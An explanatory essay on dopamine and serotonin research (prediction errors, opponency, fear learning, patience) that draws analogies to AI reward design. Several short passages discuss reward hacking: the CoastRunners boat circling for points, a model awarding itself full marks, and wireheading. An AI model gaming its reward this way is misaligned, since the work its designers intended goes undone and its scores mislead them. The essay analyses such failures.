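Researchers at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, including Francesca Greenstreet and Marcus Stephenson-Jones, found a dopamine signal that has no reward term at all. They trained mice to choose between two actions according to a sound, and recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum. There, dopamine seemed to represent an action prediction error:

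action prediction error = action taken (1 if taken, 0 if not) − how strongly the animal expected to take it

If a mouse expects an action with a strength of 0.2 and takes it, the error is 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises to 0.28, whether or not any water follows. By manipulating the signal, the researchers showed that it strengthens associations between sounds and actions that the mouse keeps repeating. Their computer model could not find the rewarding action through this kind of learning alone. It needed the ordinary prediction error to find the action first, and the second signal then turned the choice into a habit. Stephenson-Jones thinks this lets an animal rely on what it did before without working out the value each time.

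An agent with both signals learns from each of them, but only the first is a reward. The second would not lead the agent to discover a flaw in the reward function, but it might make behavior that exploits the flaw harder to remove. For example, an agent that had steered a boat around a lagoon thousands of times for points could keep circling for a while after its designers stopped awarding them.

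### Learning signals and movement signals

Dopamine also affects how vigorously animals move, so a striatal neuron that receives a burst of it must somehow distinguish a teaching signal from a movement signal. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* describes an experiment by Hee Jae Jang, Christine Constantinople and colleagues (2026) that suggests how. The researchers measured dopamine and acetylcholine together in the striatum while rats heard sounds that indicated how much water was available and where. This acetylcholine comes from cells within the striatum, not from the distant clusters that supply the cortex.

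The relative timing of dopamine and acetylcholine mattered, even though the differences were often only tens of milliseconds. When dopamine rose just after acetylcholine began to dip, the amount of dopamine predicted how the rat would behave on later trials. When dopamine rose before the dip, it had no visible relation to learning. When both rose together, dopamine predicted how vigorously the rat would turn toward the water. Acetylcholine would then control when dopamine can affect learning, rather than act as a second reward.

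These are correlations, and there are reasons not to generalize from them yet. *An anatomical hotspot for striatal dopamine-acetylcholine interactions during reward and movement* (Bouabid, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both chemicals across the whole striatum in mice. Opposed signals were concentrated in one area toward its front and outer side, whereas Jang and colleagues had recorded nearer the middle. In that area dopamine usually peaked before acetylcholine dipped, but Jang and colleagues had found no link between that order and learning. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025) reviews evidence that dopamine contributes comparatively little to movement. If that is right, there is less need for acetylcholine to distinguish dopamine signals for learning from those for movement.

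### The dispute over prediction errors

All of these accounts except the one about habits start from reward prediction errors. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, does not carry reward prediction errors. In the standard theory, an animal learns forward, by tracking how often a reward follows a cue. They propose that it learns backward, by tracking how often a cue came before a reward and whether that is more often than chance. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and sugar always follows, but sugar also arrives ten times without a tone. The forward measure is 100 percent, because sugar follows every tone, while the backward measure is 50 percent, because a tone came before only half of the sugar deliveries. In their theory, a burst of dopamine marks an event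 as important enough that the animal should learn what caused it.

They ran eleven tests in which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average 12 seconds apart. A prediction error should be largest at the first drops and shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every animal. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they liked the sugar water from the start.

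In another test, a tone came 3 seconds before the sugar, and then the experimenters permanently lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. The mice learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly, even though discounting should have made the tone less valuable. In a third test, two cues came in a row before the sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue onward. Every mouse still learned about the first cue, which the suppression should have prevented.

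Jeong and colleagues concede that their results rule out only the usual versions of the standard theory. A prediction error depends on what situation the animal thinks it is in, and modelers can describe those situations in unlimited ways. The study also covered only one brain region.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with an experiment on unannounced rewards. Mice learned that water followed an odor 75 percent of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning, while a second received the same extra water after a new odor. In both groups, the first odor now came before only half of the water, so mice that learned only by looking back from rewards to the cues before them should have responded to that odor the same way in both groups. Instead, licking after the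 first odor fell only in the group with unannounced water, and the dopamine response to it fell much further in that group than in the other.

The standard theory can explain the drop in the first group. Unannounced water makes the wait between trials valuable, so the odor is less of an improvement on waiting. Ignoring discounting, an odor worth 0.75 produces an error of 0.75 if waiting is worth nothing, but only 0.35 if waiting is worth 0.4. But Qian and colleagues had to choose how their model represents the waiting period. One common version predicted no change in either group, and another predicted a drop in both. Jeong and colleagues had criticized this flexibility. However, a neural network trained on prediction errors developed a representation much like the successful one without anyone designing it.

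*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds in defense of the backward theory, suggesting that mice in the second group treated the two odors as alike because both came before water. To those mice, an odor still preceded every reward, so they had little reason to doubt the first odor.

Several of Jeong's colleagues also found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, which the standard theory did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice on a tone followed by sugar, with either one minute or ten minutes between trials. Mice needed about 94 trials to learn with the short gap and about 9 with the long one, so both groups took roughly the same total time. A learning rate that grows with the time between rewards follows naturally from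 the backward theory. The standard theory could adopt the same rule, but it does not explain why the rule should hold.

By contrast, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found circuitry that seems built to compute the standard temporal difference error. They used light to stimulate one type of neuron in the accumbens in several patterns, including steady trains and ramps. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, dipped slightly below normal while it continued and fell when it ended. A prediction error should behave this way if the stimulated neurons represent value, and the slight dip corresponds to a discount factor below 1. They estimated the factor at 0.53 per second, at which a reward ten seconds away would count for less than a five-hundredth of its size. Masset and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had earlier estimated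 0.56, but another group's estimate was about 0.9. In a related experiment, mice learned to associate an odor with artificial dopamine stimulation instead of water. Dopamine began to respond to the odor and to dip when the stimulation did not come, but these responses were only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water.

A third position comes from *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, which found that dopamine affected mice's learning as if it set how fast they learned, not as an error signal would. Dopamine would then have roughly the job that Doya gave to acetylcholine.

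The prediction error theory has survived Jeong's challenge so far, in a looser form than before. Which theory is right makes only a limited difference to reward design, because under either one a reward function still has to determine which outcomes matter and by how much. In the backward theory, for example, sugar produces a dopamine burst in proportion to how much the animal wants it, and mice want it from birth.

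### Does any group of dopamine neurons follow its own reward?

The best candidate comes from research on addiction. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained male rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, then stopped supplying it. Weeks later, a cue that had accompanied the drug made the rats poke again. Rats that had just spent half an hour with two young companions poked less. Toy rats and anesthetized companions did not reduce the poking.

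Different dopamine neurons seemed to be active in the two situations, and each group could inhibit the other. In slices of brain tissue, activating the social neurons produced inhibitory currents in 18 of 25 drug-seeking neurons, and activating the drug-seeking neurons did the same in 18 of 23 social neurons. The inhibition used the transmitter GABA rather than dopamine. The social group also receives more input from the dorsal raphe, the main source of the forebrain's serotonin. In living rats, reactivating the social neurons reduced drug seeking, while activating dopamine neurons at random did not. Silencing the social neurons during the visit removed its protective effect, which was in any case gone a day later.

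The evidence is less clear on how separate the groups are. By labeling active neurons in tissue, Zheng and colleagues found that only about 9 percent of the dopamine neurons active in drug seeking were also active in social contact. When they followed 380 neurons in living rats, 118 responded to drug seeking and 99 to social contact. If the two responses were unrelated, about 31 neurons would be expected to show both, and 34 did. So in the living rats, neurons that responded to drug seeking were no less likely than the rest to respond to social contact.

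Even fully separate groups of neurons could learn from the same reward. On Daw and Engelhard's account, neurons can share a reward but respond to different features of a situation, and a companion and a cocaine cue have few features in common. Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, found dopamine responses closer to a common scale. In nine rats, accumbens dopamine rose when a lever offered food or a companion and fell when a tone warned of a shock. When one session included all three, the response to food was about half as large as when food came alone, as if the rats were judging each against the alternatives. But this method adds up dopamine from many neurons, so it could miss small groups that respond to only one of the three.

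Most of the variety among dopamine neurons therefore looks like a richer estimate of one reward, and it would do little to stop an agent from exploiting that reward. The boat in CoastRunners could have optimistic and pessimistic learners, several discount factors and a separate prediction error for each feature of the course, but every learner would still be predicting points, and the game gives points for hitting targets in the lagoon. Choosing by the pessimistic estimates would make the boat avoid gambles, but the targets reappear reliably, so staying in the lagoon carries little risk. The problem is even clearer when a model gives itself full marks every time. Its reward never varies, so the optimistic and pessimistic learners would agree exactly, which would look like confidence.

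The social and drug-seeking neurons might be an exception. To show that they are, an experimenter would have to change the amount of one reward without warning and find that only one group responds to the change. Zheng and colleagues recorded which neurons were active, but did not test how those neurons respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected.

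## Does serotonin oppose dopamine?

A chemical that responds to punishment would be a better candidate for a second reward signal than a subgroup of dopamine neurons. Since at least the 1980s, some neuroscientists have thought serotonin plays this role. Drugs that boost serotonin tend to suppress behavior that dopamine promotes, such as feeding and working for a reward. Animals with depleted serotonin have more trouble withholding actions that bring punishment. The dorsal raphe also sends serotonin fibers to many of the regions that dopamine neurons reach, including the striatum and the amygdala, which is important in fear.

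These findings led to the opponency hypothesis, that serotonin counteracts dopamine in learning or action. But serotonin could do that without carrying a second reward. It might represent punishment, or the negative part of the prediction error that dopamine already carries, or it might make animals less active.

### Two channels for one error

Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, modeled opponency mathematically. Part of their argument is that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, which limits how well it can signal a negative prediction error. Dopamine neurons do fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, but their resting rate is already low, and in 2002 there was no evidence that the rest of the brain could detect these drops.

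Suppose a neuron rests at 5 spikes per second and adds 5 for each unit of error. It represents an error of +3 as 20 spikes per second, but an error of −1 already brings it to zero, and −3 looks exactly the same. A second group of neurons that fires more when things go badly would solve the problem:

full error = dopamine signal − serotonin signal

Because dopamine neurons do dip a little, Daw and colleagues gave each chemical a small share of the other's errors. With an 80/20 split, an error of +1 raises dopamine by 0.8 and lowers serotonin by 0.2. An error of −1 lowers dopamine by 0.2 and raises serotonin by 0.8. In both cases, the change in dopamine minus the change in serotonin equals the original error.

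In this theory, the brain uses both dopamine and serotonin but still learns from one number. Punishments count as negative rewards, so an animal that gains 3 units of food and suffers 2 units of pain learns as if it had received 1 unit of reward. An engineer could get the same result by including a penalty in a single reward function. Combining several reward signals into one number is called scalarization, and here the method is subtraction.

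Daw and colleagues also discuss a version in which the two channels learn separate predictions. Suppose a light has come to predict food worth 1, and then the food stops. The animal could lower its prediction of good things to 0, or it could keep that prediction and learn to predict bad things worth 1 as well. The total is 0 either way, but in the second case the animal still has the old association, which would explain why a response that has died out sometimes comes back. Designers who penalized a boat for circling in a lagoon might face the same problem. The boat could stop circling but still predict points there, and it would start circling again if the prediction of a penalty faded.

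### Average reward and average punishment

The theory also covers slow changes in both chemicals. Instead of discounting later rewards, a learner can compare each reward with the average it has been getting:

prediction error = reward − average reward + value of next situation − value of present situation

Daw and colleagues illustrate this with hungry people who receive pieces of chocolate cereal at random moments. Suppose a piece worth 1 arrives on half of all steps. At first the person expects an average of 0, so each piece produces an error of +1. Once the estimated average reaches 0.5, each piece produces an error of only +0.5. If the cereal then stops, every step produces an error of −0.5 until the estimate falls. This resembles an older finding in psychology that the pleasure of a repeated reward fades and people are upset for a while when it ends.

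Daw and colleagues proposed that the slow level of serotonin represents this average reward. Serotonin would then rise when rewards are plentiful, which is consistent with its link to punishment because the average is subtracted from each new reward. By symmetry, the slow level of dopamine would represent average punishment, which would explain why some experiments found raised dopamine in animals that had received foot shocks. Fast changes in serotonin would represent errors in predicting punishment, but Daw and colleagues called this idea speculative because recordings gave only a few hints of such a signal. They also acknowledged experiments in which adding serotonin to the nucleus accumbens raised dopamine there.

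Unlike homeostatic reward, subtracting the average reward doesn't limit what an agent pursues, though it can resemble satiation. A boat that earns 2 points per second in the lagoon and 1 on the race course still does better in the lagoon, even after its average rises to 2.

### Action and inhibition

In *Opponency Revisited*, Boureau and Dayan (2010) called the 2002 account, which Dayan had helped develop, "not tenable". This was partly because it ignored the automatic responses that rewards and punishments trigger, and partly because new experiments had begun to separate the kind of outcome from the kind of behavior it called for.

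Boureau and Dayan describe behavior along two axes, one from punishment to reward and the other from inhibition to action. The axes are independent in principle, since an animal might have to act or keep still either to get food or to avoid a shock. In practice, animals find some combinations much easier than others. They readily approach food and freeze when danger threatens, but they struggle to learn that they will get food only if they stay away from it. Boureau and Dayan think evolution linked reward to action and punishment to inhibition because rewards usually have to be fetched and many dangers come from venturing out.

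The revised theory links dopamine to reward and vigorous action, and serotonin mainly to inhibition. Serotonin's link to punishment is less certain. Active escape seems to be an exception, because it is vigorous but motivated by something bad. The theory explains this with a shifting baseline. If an animal expects a shock worth −5, reaching safety at 0 is an improvement of 5, so dopamine can energize the escape as it would a run toward food.

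Boureau and Dayan also point out that two chemicals can represent more than their difference. Levels of 6 and 4 have the same difference as levels of 3 and 1, but a different sum, so the brain could use the sum to represent something else. That might be one reason dopamine and serotonin sometimes appear to cooperate. For example, dopamine is involved in appetite and serotonin in feeling full, but both increase when an animal faces a punishment it can control.

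Cools, Nakamura and Daw (2010), in *Serotonin and Dopamine*, offer a reason why reward should go with action. When rewards are plentiful, an animal that moves slowly misses more of them. Suppose an animal loses 4/t units to effort by pressing a lever in t seconds, and also loses the average outcome, meaning rewards minus punishments, for every second it spends. If the average is 1 per second, the total loss is lowest when the animal takes 2 seconds. If punishments bring the average down to 0.25, the best time is 4 seconds. An animal in a harsher environment should therefore move more slowly, without any separate instruction to hold back.

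The same calculation applies to patience. Suppose an animal can have 2 units of reward after one second or 5 units after five seconds. If the average reward is 1 unit per second, the first option is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and the second 5 − 5 = 0, so the animal should take the quick reward. If the average is 0.5, the options are worth 1.5 and 2.5, so it should wait.

Cools and colleagues connect average reward with slow dopamine and average punishment with slow serotonin. This reverses the 2002 arrangement, although Daw worked on both. They also acknowledge that some facts don't fit neatly, since researchers have linked low serotonin both to impulsiveness, in which people hold back too little, and to depression, in which people are often sluggish and dwell on bad outcomes.

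### Blocking both responses to a reward

For two decades, experimenters could not control dopamine and serotonin at once in the same animal. Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues at Stanford bred mice in which they could record and manipulate dopamine and serotonin neurons separately, and published the results in *Nature* in November 2024. They first looked for the place where the two sets of fibers overlap most. Cardozo Pinto's earlier thesis, *Convergent dopamine and serotonin reward signals govern associative learning* (2023), identifies it as the rear part of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens.

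The mice learned that a tone and a flashing light meant sugar water. When they drank, dopamine in the medial shell rose and serotonin fell. The experimenters then used light to blunt these responses by holding back the dopamine neurons and exciting the serotonin neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*, mice with both responses blunted did not learn the task, while mice with only one blunted learned it but performed worse.

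In Stanford's own account, *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, Weiler says instead that restoring either signal alone was not enough for the mice to learn. That is hard to reconcile with the first result, because a mouse with one response blunted still has the other. Weiler may be describing a different experiment, reported in Cardozo Pinto's thesis, in which the experimenters produced the dopamine rise and serotonin dip artificially. Together they were enough to make mice learn a new association, but neither was enough alone.

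In another test, the mice received different kinds of stimulation of the accumbens core, the region next to the shell, in different parts of a box. They preferred the corner where dopamine rose and serotonin fell together over corners where only one of these changes happened.

Blunting both responses also made mice drink less sugar water, though they did not treat the manipulation as unpleasant. Cardozo Pinto takes this to mean that the mice enjoyed the sugar less and so learned less from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the two chemicals carry the prediction error itself or help determine how rewarding the sugar is, which is the reward term in the error formula.

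The 2002 theory correctly predicts the fast responses. Its 80/20 split implies that an unexpected reward should produce a large rise in dopamine and a small dip in serotonin. Dayan told The Transmitter that the work "partially recapitulates" the earlier proposal and raises many more questions. But the serotonin dip doesn't give the brain an independent check on the reward, because both chemicals respond to the same sugar water.

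### Opposite effects on the same neurons

The 2024 experiments did not explain how a rise in dopamine and a fall in serotonin could have similar effects. Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, traced the similarity to D2 neurons, one of the two main types of neuron that carry signals out of the striatum. The other type is D1, and both are named after their dopamine receptors. Roughly, D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them. Dopamine excites D1 neurons and inhibits D2 neurons, so it favors action through both.

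Serotonin was harder to study because mice have 14 kinds of receptor for it. Cardozo Pinto and colleagues mapped these receptors on the striatum's neurons and found that D2 neurons are rich in kinds that excite the cell. In slices of the medial shell, adding serotonin made D2 neurons fire more but did not significantly change the firing of D1 neurons. Drugs that block the 2A and 2C receptors abolished the effect.

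The researchers also infused escitalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin, into the medial shell of living mice. The total number of active neurons stayed about the same, but activity shifted from mostly D1 neurons to mostly D2 neurons. In separate recordings, the drug raised serotonin strongly and dopamine only a little.

When a mouse drinks sugar water, the rise in dopamine inhibits its D2 neurons, which suppress action, and the fall in serotonin removes some of their excitation. Cocaine, by contrast, raises both chemicals, so dopamine inhibits the D2 neurons while serotonin excites them.

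To test whether this matters for behavior, the experimenters used gene editing to disable the 2C receptor in one type of neuron at a time. They gave the mice a low dose of cocaine in a particular place and later measured how much the mice preferred that place. Mice without working 2C receptors on their D2 neurons showed a stronger preference than control mice. Disabling the receptor in D1 neurons made no difference. Disabling the receptor didn't change how much the mice moved before they received cocaine, so they were not simply more active.

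Cardozo Pinto and colleagues describe serotonin's effect as protective and cite evidence that it also weakens the rewarding effects of nicotine, alcohol and opioids. In Harvard MCB's *Study Reveals Neural Circuit Behind the Brain’s Dopamine–Serotonin “Gas–Brake” System for Reward*, Cardozo Pinto suggests that differences in this circuit might help explain why some people are more vulnerable to addiction. The experiment measured only preference for a place and involved no punishment, so it provides little evidence about compulsive use.

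The brake stays on for cocaine but comes off for sugar, probably because cocaine raises serotonin as well as dopamine. Earlier studies found that animals become more sensitive to cocaine when experimenters reduce the serotonin it releases. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the brain detects illegitimate reward and defends itself against wireheading. Something that raised dopamine alone would not trigger this brake.

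### Whether one chemical controls the other

Serotonin could also oppose dopamine by reducing its release. Chaudun and colleagues at the University of Geneva tested for effects in both directions (*Striatal dopamine and serotonin release operate largely in parallel*). When they stimulated dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area for 15 seconds at a time, dopamine rose sharply in the nucleus accumbens, but serotonin did not change there or in the upper part of the striatum. When they stimulated serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe with pulses of light, serotonin rose strongly in both places, but average dopamine stayed level, with only a faint ripple in time with the pulses.

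The ripple may not be real. A reviewer pointed out that the mice could probably see the bright red light through their tissue, and that dopamine might have responded to the flashing. The usual control is to shine the same light into mice whose neurons are not sensitive to it. The researchers could not get approval for this under animal-welfare rules, and they acknowledge the problem. Even if the ripple is real, the researchers activated many serotonin neurons at once, more strongly than would normally happen, and still produced very little dopamine.

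These findings are compatible with the Stanford results, because two chemicals can have opposite effects on a D2 neuron without either changing how much of the other the brain releases. But they do count against the simple idea that serotonin works by lowering dopamine, at least over seconds and in these parts of the striatum.

Animals will work to have their raphe stimulated, which is harder to reconcile with opponency. Experimenters have known since the 1970s that electrical stimulation there can be rewarding, and some have since got the same result by targeting serotonin neurons with light. In *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement*, however, mice from one genetically modified line stimulated their own serotonin neurons and mice from another line did not, and for each line at least one other laboratory had found the opposite. The lines may give access to different groups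 of raphe neurons.

Mice in some studies chose to stimulate serotonin neurons in their raphe, but this may not be evidence against serotonin acting as a brake on reward. Some of these neurons also release glutamate, an ordinary transmitter that excites its target, and some of their fibers reach the ventral tegmental area, where glutamate can excite dopamine neurons. Studies that found a rewarding effect generally traced it to this excitation. The mice may therefore have been seeking the resulting dopamine, with serotonin playing little part. The experiments don't rule out opponency between the two chemicals, but they show that a serotonin neuron's activity is an unreliable guide to serotonin's own effects.

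Raphe fibers to the ventral tegmental area can also have the opposite effect. In *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward*, Browne, Abela and colleagues (2018) found that stimulating serotonin neurons made animals work less for a reward, and that this effect depended on the neurons' input to the ventral tegmental area, not to the accumbens. In the Stanford experiment, by contrast, changing serotonin's response in the accumbens did affect learning. The two experiments measured different things, since an animal can learn what a cue means without working hard for the reward that follows.

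Ilana Witten, a Princeton neuroscientist who was not involved in the Stanford study, expects opponency to depend on the region. In the lateral habenula, serotonin prevents bursts of firing that suppress dopamine neurons, so more serotonin there should mean more dopamine. Malenka does not claim that opponency is a general principle either ("deep down, I don't believe that"), and notes that serotonin in the accumbens makes animals more sociable in other settings. Dayan is somewhat more optimistic that it is general, because the shell and the core usually behave differently and opponency appeared in both. He would like to see what happens during unpleasant events, when dopamine falls in most of the accumbens but rises in parts of the medial shell.

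The idea that serotonin opposes dopamine therefore has good support in the nucleus accumbens, especially the medial shell. Researchers have found that the two chemicals respond to reward in opposite ways there, that both responses matter for learning, and that the chemicals compete on a particular type of neuron. The evidence is mixed in the ventral tegmental area, and serotonin probably helps dopamine in the habenula.

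### Fear and punishment

The most interesting part of the 2002 theory for reward design is the idea that serotonin carries errors about punishment. Research on fear provides some support. In a typical experiment, an animal hears a tone and then receives a shock, and after several pairings it freezes at the tone. The experimenters then play the tone without the shock until the animal stops freezing, a procedure called extinction.

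*Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning* (Badripour and Kim, 2026) reviews how serotonin responds as animals learn that a tone predicts a shock. Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons first respond sharply to the shock. As the animal learns, the response broadens and its onset moves toward the start of the tone. An error in predicting punishment should shift in a similar way, much as dopamine's response moves from juice to the light that predicts it.

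The slow changes are harder to explain. Activity between trials climbs as tone and shock are paired, then declines during extinction. In the 2002 theory, slow serotonin represents average reward, which should not climb while an animal is receiving shocks. The version by Cools and colleagues, in which it represents average punishment, fits better. But in one experiment, repeated shocks without the tone did not significantly raise slow serotonin, although average punishment must have risen. Badripour and Kim think the slow component may help maintain the learned link between tone and shock.

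Manipulating serotonin in the amygdala and the connected bed nucleus of the stria terminalis affects fear in broadly the expected direction. During learning, exciting the raphe neurons that reach the basal amygdala made animals freeze more, both then and during extinction. Exciting the same neurons only during extinction had no effect. When raphe neurons that reach the bed nucleus were excited during learning, animals were also more fearful in a later test, but exciting those that reach the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect fear.

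There are exceptions. Destroying serotonin fibers in the lateral amygdala increased fear, whereas destroying them over a wider area severely impaired fear memory. Exciting the serotonin neurons that reach the central amygdala increased fear, but preventing those neurons from making serotonin had no detectable effect.

The 2C receptor also affects fear. Mice that lack it throughout the body get over a learned fear faster, and drugs that block it can prevent the increase in fear that follows a single dose of citalopram, another antidepressant that slows serotonin's removal. The receptor therefore helps keep fear strong and, in the accumbens, helps limit cocaine's appeal. We would expect both effects if serotonin generally pushes animals away from things.

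Drug treatments have less consistent effects. A single dose of citalopram before learning usually makes animals more fearful, but three weeks of treatment before learning made them less so. Three weeks of treatment between learning and extinction slowed extinction. Badripour and Kim suspect that long treatment saturates the slow component of serotonin, though that would not explain why fluoxetine, a similar drug, often has very little effect.

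Fear experiments also do not easily separate punishment from inhibition. Researchers usually measure fear by how much an animal freezes, and a chemical that only discouraged movement in threatening situations would also increase freezing. Researchers check that the animal moves normally elsewhere, but this doesn't show whether serotonin makes the shock seem worse or makes the animal more likely to keep still when it expects one.

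In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) gave 90 healthy volunteers a drug that boosts dopamine (l-DOPA), one that acts on serotonin (citalopram) or a placebo. The volunteers had to learn when to act and when to hold back in order to gain rewards or avoid punishments. If serotonin mainly represents punishment, citalopram should have had its largest effect when there was something to lose. Instead, it made people less inclined to hold back whether they were pursuing a reward or avoiding a punishment. The effect of l-DOPA was different but not opposite, in that it weakened the usual link between reward and action.

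Citalopram also had the opposite effect from the one expected if serotonin acts as a brake, since more serotonin should have made people hold back more. One possible reason is that the drug lowered serotonin activity. Cools and colleagues explain that a single dose of this type of drug can leave so much serotonin around the raphe neurons that they fire less, which may reduce serotonin activity overall. The result would then fit theories that link serotonin to inhibition, but it would still not be evidence that serotonin has a special role in punishment.

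Direct measurements in people are rare. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* describes one participant in whom dopamine in the caudate nucleus, part of the upper striatum, tracked how likely each type of trial was given the previous trial, and serotonin mirrored dopamine. A single participant cannot establish much, and the likelihood of a trial is neither a reward nor a punishment.

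## Does serotonin set patience, learning speed or willingness to act?

Serotonin could change how long an animal waits for something it already wants, how much it learns from each outcome, or how readily it pursues what is available, all without signaling reward or punishment. Each idea has a theory behind it, and experimenters have tested the one about patience most thoroughly.

### Longer waits for food

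Early recordings from rats fit Doya's idea that serotonin makes animals more patient by raising the discount factor. The rats had to hold their noses in a hole until a reward came, and many serotonin neurons in the raphe fired steadily while they waited. According to *The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity*, the neurons fired more while rats waited for the reward than while they waited in the same posture for a tone. When a rat gave up, the firing had already stopped.

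Doya's laboratory then tested whether the activity causes the waiting. In a 2014 experiment described in OIST's *Fed Up with Waiting?*, the researchers used light to activate serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe while mice waited. The mice waited about 30 percent longer before giving up. Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen (2015) got a similar result in another laboratory, reported in *Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing*. They also found that the mice neither sought nor avoided the stimulation, which suggests that the mice didn't wait longer simply because they enjoyed it.

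In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) varied how likely the food was and when it came. A mouse triggered a tone, then held its nose at a food site for a set time to get a pellet. On some trials no pellet came, and the researchers measured how long the mouse waited before it left. Blue light activated the serotonin neurons on half the trials, and yellow light served as the control on the rest.

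| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay | Wait without activation | Wait with activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 s | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 50% | 1 | 3 s | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
| 25% | 1 | 3 s | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 3 s | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |
| 75% | 1 | 6 s | 11.00 s | 12.23 s |
| 75% | 1 | 10 s | 17.55 s | 19.40 s |
| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 s | 13.51 s | 18.05 s |

Activation clearly lengthened the wait when food was likely but did not when food was unlikely. The small difference when the chance of food was 50 percent was not significant, but only three mice took that test, so a weak effect is possible. Ordinary mice, whose neurons do not respond to light, waited equally long under both colors of light.

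### A higher discount factor or more confidence?

These results are awkward for the discount-factor theory. In its simplest form, the value of waiting is

value = chance of food × number of pellets × discount factor^delay

A 25 percent chance of three pellets and a 75 percent chance of one both average 0.75 pellets. If activation raised the discount factor, it should have lengthened the wait in both cases, but it did so in only one. The results with unpredictable delays are also a problem for the theory. Activation added 4.5 seconds to the wait when the delay was 2, 6 or 10 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds when it was always 6, even though the average delay was the same. The occasional long delay does not explain the difference, because activation added less than 2 seconds when the delay was always 10.

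Miyazaki and colleagues propose that serotonin makes the mouse more confident that food is coming. The mouse starts each trial with an estimate of how likely food is, called the prior. As time passes without a pellet, it becomes more likely that this is one of the trials with no food:

chance that food is still coming = (prior × share still to come) ÷ (prior × share still to come + 1 − prior)

The "share still to come" is the fraction of pellets that would normally arrive later than this moment. Suppose a mouse leaves once the chance that a pellet is still coming drops below 20 percent. With a prior of 0.75, it leaves when the share still to come falls to about 8 percent. If serotonin raises the prior to 0.95, it stays until the share falls to about 1 percent.

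The same boost in confidence keeps the mouse waiting longer when the timing of pellets varies more, because late pellets are then more plausible. If pellets arrive around 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, the boost makes the mouse leave at 8.2 seconds instead of 7.4. With a standard deviation of 3 seconds, it leaves at 12.7 seconds instead of 10.1.

The model explains the timing results well, but it explains less well why activation did not prolong waiting when food was unlikely. Miyazaki and colleagues assumed that serotonin raises a high prior more than a low one. In their formula, a prior of 0.75 becomes 0.89, but a prior of 0.25 becomes only 0.30. They acknowledge that several of the model's assumptions are arbitrary.

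These results also rule out only simple discounting. A mouse might combine a discount factor with beliefs about whether food is still coming. Greater patience would then matter most when the remaining delay could be long, which is when activating serotonin neurons had its largest effect.

Serotonin might instead slow the mouse's sense of time. Activating serotonin neurons lengthened the wait by 11 to 13 percent at all three fixed delays, much as a slow internal clock would. But in the 2014 experiment, activating the neurons only early in the wait made no difference, although a clock slowed during that period should still have been behind at the end.

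On the trials these experiments measured, no food was coming, so waiting was a mistake. Serotonin made the mice worse at noticing this. An agent with a similar signal would be more likely to reach distant rewards, but it would take longer to give up a pursuit that no longer brought rewards.

### Different kinds of patience in different places

The light in these experiments activated serotonin neurons that reach much of the forebrain. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that released serotonin in one target area at a time. Releasing it in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps predict outcomes, lengthened the wait by 12 percent when the delay was always 6 seconds and by 21 percent when it varied from 2 to 10 seconds. Activating the raphe in the same mice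 lengthened the wait by 13 and 35 percent, respectively. In the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps animals judge time, serotonin affected waiting only when the delay varied. It had no effect in the nucleus accumbens, although separate measurements confirmed that the light released serotonin there.

Changing one prior by different amounts in different areas was not enough to fit these results. The researchers therefore gave the two frontal areas separate beliefs about when food would arrive, and gave the orbitofrontal cortex four times the weight of the other area. The revised model reproduces the data, but they chose its settings to match the waiting times it was meant to explain.

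The accumbens result contrasts with an experiment by Xu and colleagues, which Miyazaki and colleagues discuss. Animals chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, which tests the discount factor more directly. Inhibiting raphe serotonin neurons at the moment of choice made the animals more impulsive, and activating them made the animals more patient. Manipulating only the serotonin fibers in the accumbens had the same effects.

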